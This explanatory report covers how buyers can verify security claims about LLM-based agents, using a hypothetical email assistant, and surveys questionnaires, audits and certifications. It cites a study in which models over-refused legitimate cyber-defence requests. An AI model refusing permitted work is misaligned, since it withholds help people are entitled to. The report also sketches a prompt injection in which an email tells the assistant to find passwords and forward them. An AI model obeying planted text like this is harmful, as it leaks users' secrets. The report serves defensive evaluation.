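# Verifying security claims about AI systems: questionnaires, audits, architecture and red-team results

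## Security claims about language models and why repeated tests differ

A company buying software usually asks the vendor for evidence that the product is secure, such as a completed questionnaire, an auditor's report, and perhaps a certificate or the results of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). These methods were developed for conventional software, where a program that handles an input correctly once will handle the same input correctly again. Products built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce different outputs from the same input, a property engineers call non-determinism. An assistant that passes a test once may therefore fail when the test is repeated. How much this matters depends on what the vendor has claimed.

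### An assistant that reads company email

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that reads employees' email, searches the company's internal files and can send messages. A salesperson tells it to find the latest price list and reply to a customer, and it does. Such a product is an agent. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why these systems vary, use the term for an application in which a model plans, calls tools, observes the results and takes further actions, as well as writing text. The vendor makes four claims about its assistant:

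- Process: the vendor reviews its own staff's access to customer data every quarter.
- Data handling: the vendor deletes prompts, the text that customers and their systems send to the model, after 30 days.
- Structural: no mail leaves the company without a person's approval.
- Behavioural: the assistant resists 99% of prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in the material it reads.

The claims about access reviews and deletion would read the same for a payroll system, because they concern people and databases. The model's output doesn't affect whether they are true.

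The approval claim is structural because it concerns what the surrounding system permits. If the mail server rejects every outgoing message that lacks a person's approval, the claim holds whatever the model writes, and a single unapproved message that gets sent refutes it. The 99% claim is behavioural because it concerns what the model will do, so it can only be true at some rate. A single attack can neither refute this claim, which allows for one success in a hundred, nor give it much support, since an assistant that resisted only half of all attacks would pass the same test half the time.

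### The terms in the vendor's claims

A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker needs only an email address to target an employee who uses the email assistant. A message that looks like an invoice query might contain a line telling the assistant to search the files for passwords and forward them. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, here the employee, who words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse.

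Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an attacker would. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reached the goal. The two measures can differ greatly. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 mailboxes and succeeds once on each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

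A test also needs a judge to decide whether an attempt reached the goal. The judge may be a person, a program that checks whether a message went out, or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) drew 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. A keyword judge that only looked for phrases of refusal found at least one success for every request. When the author read the answers, an informal count put the figure at about 42% of requests; some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. A buyer can learn very little from a vendor's "99%" unless the vendor also names the attacks, the attempt budget and the judge.

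"Attestation" also needs care because it has three meanings in this field. Self-attestation is a vendor's own statement that it meets a requirement, usually in a questionnaire. An attestation report, such as the common SOC 2 report, is an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, which are the measures that prevent or detect failures. In remote attestation, hardware produces a cryptographically signed record of which software it is running. An accountant's opinion could provide evidence about the quarterly access reviews, and a chip's signature could show which program is handling the mail, but neither measures how often prompt injections against that program succeed.

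### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Usually it picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and this is what engineers mean by sampling. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability spreads. If *z_i* is the score of token *i* and *T* the temperature, the probability of that token is

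*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

Hydari and Iqbal use a toy example of a customer-support agent that has four possible next steps, each a single token: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The scores stay the same while the temperature changes.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
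| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent denies the request about once in fifty runs, so a tester who tries it five times has roughly a nine in ten chance of never seeing a denial. In an agent, an unlikely token can change which tool is called as well as the phrasing, and the tool's result then becomes part of the model's next input.

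The "random" draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that repeats its sequence exactly if it starts from the same number, called the seed. A tester who controls the seed can therefore, in principle, replay a sampled answer. Setting the temperature to zero is simpler. The software then always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

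### Different answers at temperature zero

In practice, a language model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

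Repeated tests differ because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One customer's answer thus depends very slightly on how busy the server is. The difference usually disappears, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Many engineers had blamed the parallel cores of graphics chips, which can finish their work in any order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause, since the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave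 identical bits 1,000 times in a row.

The researchers then rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary server and 42 seconds on the faster of two repeatable versions.

Variation between repeated runs matters to a buyer if it can turn a refusal into compliance, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives some evidence that it can. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had another language model judge whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed. At temperature zero,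 5% to 12% still did. Part of that is noise in the judge, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changed verdicts for one of the models. All four models are also much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so the percentages may not carry over.

Numerical differences also matter above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they significantly affect token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but have a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. Fixing the seed does not eliminate these differences on a hosted service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sparse but real divergences in thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI.

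Two open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have optional modes designed to make results repeatable, though vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes its mode as a beta. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs in *Vosti*. They compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server split the prompt, and its reuse of stored work. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four repeatable configurations matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, also a small model, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores does not necessarily change the words of the answer. Their own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also comes with a machine-checked proof of repeatability for a fixed model and configuration, assuming the compiler and a few other components work correctly.

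Slower output remains an obstacle to repeatable inference. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's repeatable mode forced all of them onto slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. The researchers suspect that this slowdown is why operators largely confine repeatable inference to debugging and verification. They propose a faster design that rechecks only the requests that need repeatable answers.

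A buyer of the email assistant may not have access to any of this. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. If the vendor has built on either model, the buyer cannot turn sampling off and has to repeat the test and count failures. The number of repeats needed depends on the rate the vendor claims.

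### Small changes of wording

Sampling and numerical differences make a language model non-deterministic in the strict sense, because the same input to the same system can produce different outputs. People often also use "non-determinism" to describe sensitivity to wording and changes to the model itself, but perfectly repeatable inference would remove neither.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on test results. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. Wording also affects how often models refuse requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) draws on 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of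 equivalent requests without them. This sensitivity can also help attackers. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that replacing the most sensitive word in a harmful request made the small open-weight models it covers less likely to refuse, although their answers became only slightly more harmful.

Consistent answers to a repeated prompt do not guarantee consistent answers when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) measured the effect of rewording separately from sampling noise. Models ranked genes from a fixed table of experimental results, under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. For some models the two lists overlapped almost completely and for others hardly at all, even where each prompt gave highly stable answers on repeated runs. The prompts differed a little in emphasis, so part of the gap may be a fair response to a different instruction. Similarly, an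 email assistant that ignores a planted instruction in all 1,000 repeated tests might obey a paraphrase of it.

Sensitivity to phrasing is a bigger problem for security than for accuracy, because the attacker chooses the wording. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) describes how models in the now dated GPT-4 series can look robust on a single prompt but prove fragile when a tester rephrases it slightly.

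*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues against repeatable inference as a default. It argues that a test recording one fixed answer per prompt underestimates the rare dangerous answers, and that under repeatable inference an attack that works once will keep working. Its evidence counts more against testing with a single run than against repeatable servers. A tester can still vary the seed and the phrasing on a repeatable server, and can reconstruct a failure far more easily afterwards.

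### Changes behind the same product name

The vendor of the email assistant may well rent its model from another company, and that model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for example, points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updates it regularly. Models with more specific names can change too. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who rely on image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

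OpenAI announced these changes to developers, so the company that bought the email assistant will hear of them only if the vendor passes the news on. Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may also replace a model without announcing it, in which case the buyer would have to detect the change from outside.

The rest of the product also changes. The vendor edits its standing instructions to the model or adds a tool, and new mail arrives every day. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. To rerun last quarter's injection test under the same conditions, the vendor would need the same model version and a saved copy of everything the model read at the time: the mailbox, the search results, the list of tools and the standing instructions.

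## What security questionnaires can and cannot establish

Most buyers send a vendor a security questionnaire before they test anything. It consists mostly of yes-or-no questions about the vendor's controls. The answers are self-attestation, so the buyer has only the vendor's word for them. The buyer of the email assistant can still learn useful things from them, such as whether the vendor reviews its staff's access and which company supplies the model. The answers are much weaker evidence that the assistant resists 99% of prompt injections, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't give a rate.

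### How a questionnaire works

The buyer's risk team first estimates how much damage the vendor could do, and often chooses the questions based on that estimate. The vendor's staff answer them, add comments and attach documents such as security policies or a SOC 2 report. The buyer's analyst then scores the answers, follows up on the weak ones and may ask the vendor to fix a problem before the purchase.

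Some buyers write their own questions. Others use or adapt a standard set, which spares vendors from answering the same question in dozens of wordings.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security frameworks for cloud services, has a standard questionnaire devoted entirely to AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Its questions follow the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of 247 controls in 18 areas described in Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). Vendors answer yes-or-no questions and can use another section to justify their answers and supply evidence.

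The organisation Shared Assessments publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire in three lengths. Universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), and EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) added questions about AI. A vendor completes the HECVAT once a year and can send the same file to every university that asks.

The counts below for the SIG and the HECVAT come from State of AI, an unsigned compilation that credits the two publishers.

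| Questionnaire | Number of questions | Questions on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | 320 | All |
| SIG 2026 | 128 (Lite), 627 (Core) or 1,936 (Detail) | No separate count |
| HECVAT 4 | 321 | 32 |

Buyers typically score a questionnaire by giving each question a weight and adding up the weights of the satisfactory answers. One of the HECVAT's AI questions is whether the vendor limits the model's permissions by default, so that the model can reach only the data and tools a task needs. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, an online guide to this question, gives it the maximum weight of 10.

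A total score can hide the answer that matters most. Suppose a buyer asks the email assistant's vendor 100 equally weighted questions and is satisfied with 99 of the answers. The vendor scores 99%, even if its one bad answer is that the assistant can send mail without approval. The HECVAT addresses this by letting a university mark questions as "non-negotiable" and see those answers together on a separate sheet. A score of 99% also doesn't mean that the assistant resists 99% of attacks.

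Another weakness of standard questions is that they cover the vendor in general. Two founders of SecureOS, which sells an alternative, argue in an ISACA article that the risk depends on how the buyer uses the product. They have an interest in saying so, but the point clearly applies to the email assistant. With the same vendor answers, the assistant is far more dangerous in the mailbox of a finance director who approves payments than in one that receives only newsletters.

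### Published answers and the STAR registry

A vendor can also publish its answers. The Cloud Security Alliance keeps a public register of cloud and AI services called the STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) Registry. To reach STAR for AI Level 1, a vendor submits a completed AI-CAIQ, and the Alliance lists the service with the questionnaire attached. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that Level 1 involves no third-party audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment.

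The same page lists "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among the benefits of a route that has no outside audit. A hurried buyer who sees the word "certification" on a vendor's website could reasonably assume that an outsider had checked the answers.

Publishing the answers has some value because a competitor, a former employee or a regulator can read and challenge them, which is much harder when a vendor sends a spreadsheet privately to one customer. Buyers should still check the date and version. For example, a Cloud Security Alliance (2025) registry entry for an insurance product called AI Hub shows answers dated 4 November 2025 to version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire. The Alliance has since published version 1.1. A vendor may also have changed its model several times since it filled in the form.

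A vendor can earn an additional badge by having a language model grade its answers. The Alliance launched this service, Valid-AI-ted, in June 2025 for its older cloud questionnaire and now offers it for the AI-CAIQ too. *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks* (Knowles, 2025) explains how it worked at launch. The model scored each answer against the Alliance's guidance, and the vendor received a private report with a score for every question. Vendors that met the standard got the badge, and those that fell short could revise their answers and resubmit. Alliance members could resubmit without limit, while others paid $595 and could resubmit ten times.

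The grader works only from the vendor's written answers. It can pick out answers that are vague or beside the point, which helps buyers who would otherwise have to read hundreds of answers of uneven quality. But it cannot check whether the vendor does what the answers describe, so a vendor with a poor mark can earn the same badge by rewriting its answers as by improving its security.

### A prompt-injection question for the email assistant

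In the AI-CAIQ, vendors report whether they have put each control in place. Bregkou names AIS-15 as the matrix's control for prompt injection. It calls for mechanisms that let the model distinguish a user's instructions from data and from system instructions, which are the vendor's own standing instructions to the model. The email assistant's vendor therefore has to say, in substance, whether it has such mechanisms.

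Suppose a vendor keeps its standing instructions in a separate system message, puts markers around every incoming email, and tells the model to treat anything between them as information and never as an order. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) include special markers and separate message roles among the things an auditor should look for. If a questionnaire asks whether the product separates instructions from untrusted content, the vendor can truthfully answer "yes".

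That "yes" doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Markers make a model less likely to follow an instruction in an email, but they don't prevent it from doing so, and how much they help depends on the model and the attacker's wording. An assistant that resists half of all injections and one that resists 99% can use identical markers, and their vendors would give identical answers.

The answer may not cover every route into the model either. The email assistant also reads the company's internal files, and an attacker could hide an instruction in a shared document or an attachment. A vendor that marks off emails but not search results still has a mechanism of the kind the control describes. An auditor following the guidelines would ask for an inventory of every feature that uses a model and examine a sample. A buyer with only the completed questionnaire doesn't know whether the vendor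 made such an inventory before answering.

Many of the checks listed for AIS-15 concern the person typing, such as whether the product labels its input fields clearly and stops users' text from passing as system instructions. Those checks suit a public chatbot with hostile users better than the email assistant, where the attack arrives in a stranger's message. The control mentions data as well as user input, but a vendor could guard carefully against hostile users and do little about attacks in incoming messages.

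A second control, AIS-09, covers filtering hostile input. It gives the vendor a lot of discretion: the vendor should filter or block input "as necessary" and according to its own policies. Under the more demanding audit guidance, auditors should confirm that the vendor carries out red-teaming periodically, that the exercises reflect attacks on AI applications, and that the vendor uses the findings to improve its filters. A buyer can ask for the same red-team reports, which the vendor can include in the AI-CAIQ's section for evidence. A dated report that lists the attacks, the number of attempts and who or what judged the results gives the buyer something to examine, which a "yes" alone does not.

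Questionnaires work better for the vendor's other claims. For example, "yes" is a complete answer to whether the vendor reviews staff access every quarter, and the buyer can ask to see the records of the last four reviews. The vendor's claim that it deletes data after 30 days is similar.

The claim that no mail leaves without approval falls in between. Control AIS-11 calls for security boundaries around agents, and a vendor could answer "yes" whether the mail server enforces the approval or the vendor has merely instructed the model to ask for it before sending anything. Only enforcement by the server supports a structural claim, because an injected instruction could lead the model to send mail without asking. The audit guidelines distinguish the two cases by having auditors verify that the boundaries are technically enforced. A buyer can do the same by asking what stops the message if the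 model tries to send it without approval.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits and that it runs red-team exercises suited to its own use of the product. If customers shouldn't rely solely on a provider's audits, they have even less reason to rely solely on questionnaire answers that nobody has audited.

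### Surveys of trust in questionnaires

Many people who send questionnaires doubt the answers. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) reports a survey of 154 professionals who assess vendors. Only 34% said they believed vendors' answers, and 14% were highly confident that vendors met the security requirements. Yet respondents from 81% of the programmes said that at least three-quarters of their vendors passed the questionnaire with no exceptions. Respondents who used longer questionnaires were no more likely to believe the answers than those who used short ones.

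The report offers a plausible explanation for the gap between the pass rate and the level of trust. A vendor that answers "yes" to a question about fixing software flaws probably does fix them, but the buyer doesn't know whether it fixes them well enough. Similarly, a vendor can have a defence against prompt injection that doesn't work.

The survey predates the products discussed here. It is also open to bias, because RiskRecon sells cybersecurity ratings, which compete with questionnaires, and many respondents had attended its workshops. About two-thirds worked in finance. Particular caution is needed with the finding that respondents whose firms used ratings and other methods alongside questionnaires were more confident than those whose firms used questionnaires alone.

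ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reports a much larger and more recent survey, carried out by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 1,465 practitioners in North America, Asia-Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. ProcessUnity sells software for managing vendor assessments, and the report recommends more automation. Of the respondents, 53% rated their assessments as effective in reducing the likelihood of a breach through a vendor, but only 49% said that their organisation measured effectiveness. About half of those who measure it track the increase in the number of assessments they complete, according to the Ponemon Institute's summary of the same survey, *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, and this may not show much about security.

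In the same survey, 63% of respondents said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours. On average, 27% of vendors never respond, and 43% of responses need follow-up or remediation. Only 16% of organisations complete at least 90% of the fixes before they start using the vendor.

ProcessUnity contrasts the respondents' confidence with their experience of breaches, reporting that 90% of organisations had at least one breach or security incident through a third party in the past year. That figure appears to include the 4% who were unsure, which would leave 86%. In the 2020 survey, only 9% of respondents reported a breach through a vendor over two or three years (the report gives both periods), while 30% preferred not to answer. The true rate is very unlikely to have risen from 9% to 86%. The later survey also counted security incidents, and it drew on a different group of people. The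 size of the gap suggests that these figures depend heavily on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

Neither survey measured whether vendors' answers were accurate. A respondent who distrusts questionnaires may be wrong, and a breach at a vendor doesn't show what the vendor had written on its form. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to compare particular answers with an inspection of the same systems or with later breaches. Cyber insurers are in a good position to do this, because applicants describe their controls before a policy starts and report their losses afterwards. Even a strong link between answers and losses in insurers' records would mostly concern conventional controls such as backups and login security, so it wouldn't show that answers about prompt injection are also predictive.

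### Answers drafted by AI

A well-written answer used to be modest evidence in itself, because someone at the vendor had to understand the question to write it. Now vendors can copy one. Wolfia's *How do you prevent prompt injection attacks in your AI features?* is a web page with a model answer that any company can adapt. It covers separating instructions from untrusted content, checking actions before they run, limiting what the model can reach, and adversarial testing. This is good advice, and following it will make a product safer, but a vendor can give the same answer without doing any of these things.

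Other products draft all the answers about AI. Aguardic sells software that takes a buyer's questionnaire, picks out the questions about AI and returns an editable draft with references to laws and standards. According to its website, the answers describe controls that "become live once your workspace is set up". A vendor could send a buyer an accurate description of a control that isn't running yet. The buyer can guard against this by asking when the control started and requesting a record of it in operation.

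Buyers are also automating their side. In the ProcessUnity survey, 44% of organisations had fully or partly adopted AI to assess vendors. An EDUCAUSE (2026) training session in August taught universities to use generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and write follow-up questions. It also covered the risks and which decisions should stay with people. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026) provides the AI-CAIQ in formats that software can process.

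One language model could therefore write a vendor's answers, a second could grade them for a badge, and a third could review them for the buyer, without anyone looking at the product. Automation is still useful if it starts from evidence. Software that fetches last quarter's access-review record and attaches it to the answer gives the buyer more evidence than an employee who ticks "yes" from memory.

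### The case for questionnaires

The strongest practical argument for questionnaires is that they take fewer resources than red-teaming. Each assessment takes more than 40 hours, but a red-team exercise needs specialists and access to the product, and a buyer with hundreds of vendors can't commission one for each. Sharing answers reduces the work further. A university can reuse a HECVAT that the vendor has already completed, and anybody can read a STAR listing.

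Questions also reveal when a vendor has no answer. If the email assistant's vendor can't name the company that supplies its model, or has never considered what happens when an email contains instructions, the buyer has learned something important just by asking. GovRAMP, which assesses cloud products for American state and local governments, publishes a guide to questions about AI for public buyers. The guide notes that a direct question can prompt a busy provider to disclose AI it has recently added, but also states that the questions don't guarantee security.

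A negative answer is more informative than a positive one, in part because a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness. A vendor that says it has not tested for prompt injection is probably telling the truth. Silence is harder to interpret, since the vendor may be hiding something or may be too small to answer every customer's questionnaire.

A written answer can have legal consequences. If it turns out to be false, the buyer can show what the vendor said before the sale, and a contract can make the answers binding. Regulators can also act on vendors' statements. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a false statement generated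 by a model). The Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in future, it would disclose what they meant and how it had calculated them.

Pieces made its claim in marketing material rather than a questionnaire, but vendors use both to win customers. The Attorney General could challenge the claimed error rate because it was a specific number that an investigator could compare with evidence. A vendor that says only that it "has mechanisms" against prompt injection has told the truth even if most attacks succeed, so its answer gives a buyer or regulator very little to enforce. Legal action also comes late. At least four major Texas hospitals were already supplying patient data to Pieces when the Attorney General announced the settlement.

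## What audit reports and certificates establish

Questionnaire answers come from the vendor alone, but an outsider examines evidence before issuing an audit report or certificate. American software buyers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). If the accountant did the work properly, the report is good evidence that the email assistant's vendor reviews its staff's access every quarter. It is very weak evidence that the assistant resists 99% of prompt injections, because a SOC 2 examination doesn't require anyone to attack the assistant and count how many attacks succeed.

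### How a SOC 2 examination works

The AICPA created SOC 2 after buyers had spent years misreading reports made under an older standard, SAS 70. According to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the AICPA issued SAS 70 in 1992 for outside services that could affect a customer's financial statements. Buyers came to treat the reports as proof of security, although the provider chose which controls the auditor examined. SOC 2 took over this role after 2010, setting common criteria and requiring the provider's managers to put their claims in writing.

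Before a SOC 2 examination starts, the vendor hires the accountant and decides which products and systems the report will cover. The report must address security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A vendor that sells a calendar and an email assistant could get a report on the calendar alone and truthfully advertise that it has a SOC 2 report.

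Management then writes a description of the system, covering the service, the infrastructure, the people who run it and the controls. It signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria. The accountant tests these statements.

How much the accountant tests depends on the type of report. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For the email assistant, a Type 1 examination could establish that the vendor has a sensible procedure for reviewing access. In a Type 2 examination covering a year, the accountant would ask for the records of past reviews, check who carried them out, and see whether the vendor removed the flagged accounts. The vendor claims to carry out these reviews every quarter, so the buyer needs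 a Type 2 report.

In a Type 2 report, the accountant lists each control with its test and result. If the vendor skipped one of four scheduled reviews, the accountant records an exception. The opinion can still be favourable, because the accountant may decide that other controls made up for the lapse or that it was too small to matter. A buyer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss a failure in a control it cares about. Only more serious failures lead to an adverse opinion or a qualified one, meaning that the vendor met the criteria except in some stated respect. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. Vendors often reply to exceptions in a section at the end of the report, which the accountant doesn't audit.

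Subcontractors are a bigger problem for AI products. The email assistant's vendor may rent both its servers and its model, and SOC 2 allows it to leave those suppliers' controls out of the examination, which auditors call the carve-out method. The report then lists what the vendor expects its suppliers to do, but the auditor doesn't test whether they do it. The company that runs the model could therefore see every email the assistant processes without having its controls examined. A buyer needs the model provider's own report and has to check that it covers the same service over the same period.

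The report may also assume that customers do certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. These assumptions matter a lot if the customer's administrators can switch off the approval step, because an auditor could correctly find that the step works as designed while a particular customer sends mail without it.

Finally, a report for the year to 30 June provides no evidence about a model that the vendor adopted that September. Vendors often cover the time since the audit period ended with a letter stating that their controls haven't changed materially, but management writes this letter, so it is self-attestation.

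### The 2017 criteria and AI products

The criteria now in force date from 2017, long before companies sold email assistants built on language models, but they are general enough to apply to these products. Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, suggests controls that an AI company could include, such as restricted access to model code and datasets, logs of the model's behaviour and a version record for every change to the model. The criteria also cover risks from suppliers.

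A version record is particularly useful to the buyer of the email assistant. If the vendor shows a red-team result from May, the buyer should be able to tell from the record whether the vendor has changed the model since. The accountant can test the record like any other log of software changes.

The vendor's promise to delete prompts after 30 days fits best under confidentiality, which includes the disposal of confidential information. A report limited to security might not test that promise, so the buyer should check on the first pages which categories the report covers before looking for the control.

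Processing integrity, one of the categories a SOC 2 report can cover, concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. The audit firm Schellman argues that it is very relevant to AI, and says companies should monitor for and correct invalid outputs, including those caused by hallucinations or poisoned data. Yet it is typically one of the rarest categories in SOC 2 reports, because companies have mostly thought it applied to businesses that handle transactions, such as payroll providers and claims processors.

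Adding processing integrity to the audit would help less than the name suggests, because the audit still wouldn't measure the assistant's error rate. The vendor decides how to meet the criteria, and might have an employee review 50 of the assistant's replies each week. The accountant can establish that the employee did this and reported the errors. A vendor that finds errors every week and corrects them could get the same favourable opinion as one that finds none.

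The report can support the vendor's structural claim only if management included the relevant control in its description. If the description included the control "the mail server rejects any outgoing message without a recorded approval", the accountant would test it, perhaps by inspecting the server's configuration and trying to send an unapproved message, and the buyer could read the result. A favourable opinion is not evidence about a control that management left out.

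The 2017 criteria set no maximum success rate for prompt injection. An accountant could confirm that the vendor commissions a red-team exercise twice a year and follows up the findings. This would support a claim about the vendor's process, but the assistant might still behave poorly.

### The 2026 drafts

In October 2026 the AICPA published a proposed revision of its SOC 2 criteria. According to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026), new "points of focus" would cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management, and the risks of automated decisions. The revision would also merge overlapping criteria and remove some that are no longer necessary.

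In the current criteria, a point of focus describes what a good control would usually address. It guides the vendor and the auditor, but a vendor can meet a criterion without satisfying every point under it. If the AICPA keeps this arrangement, the new points will make it much harder for an auditor to overlook prompt injection in a product like the email assistant. A vendor would have to explain what it does about manipulated prompts, or why it does nothing. But an auditor could still find the controls suitable at two vendors with very different attack success rates.

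The AICPA will accept comments on the proposed criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier. A buyer who wants the new topics covered before then can ask the vendor to adopt the criteria early, or ask for the same evidence directly.

A separate AICPA draft would update the rules for how a vendor's management describes its information system. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the AICPA was seeking comments on it. These rules matter because the description defines what the accountant tests. For an AI product, a buyer would want the description to name the model and its provider, list the tools the model can use, and explain which actions need a person's approval. A description of "an AI-powered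 assistant hosted in the cloud" would omit all of this.

KPMG, another accounting firm, also lists the description among the parts of a SOC examination that AI may affect, and adds the audit team's competence. Judging the quality of a vendor's injection tests requires someone who knows how attackers adapt to a defence. A firm could be excellent at checking access reviews, which takes ordinary audit skills, without employing such a person.

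### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI Level 2

Vendors increasingly offer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. A "management system" here means the policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and routine for correcting problems that an organisation uses to run itself. A certifier examines the organisation's documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

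The standard requires an organisation to identify the risks of its AI, decide what to do about them and keep records. It doesn't set a level of performance the resulting product must reach. The email assistant's vendor might identify prompt injection as a risk, add markers around incoming emails, judge the remaining risk acceptable and document the decision. A competitor might follow the same steps and build an approval gate into the mail server, and both vendors could earn the certificate.

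The certificate still has some value. A certified vendor should have a named person responsible for AI risks and a procedure for dealing with reports of failures. If a customer discovers that a new kind of email defeats the assistant, somebody is then more likely to fix the problem and check for similar ones. A buyer can learn more by reading the certificate's scope, since a certificate for the vendor's research department may not cover the assistant. The buyer can also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor has adopted and justifies the ones it has excluded.

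A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, covering matters such as what audit teams must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. Accreditation bodies, which supervise certifiers, can use it to decide whom to approve. It should reduce the number of certificates from auditors who don't understand AI or who spend too little time on the audit. Certifiers still audit the management system, so even an excellent audit under ISO/IEC 42006 won't produce an attack success rate.

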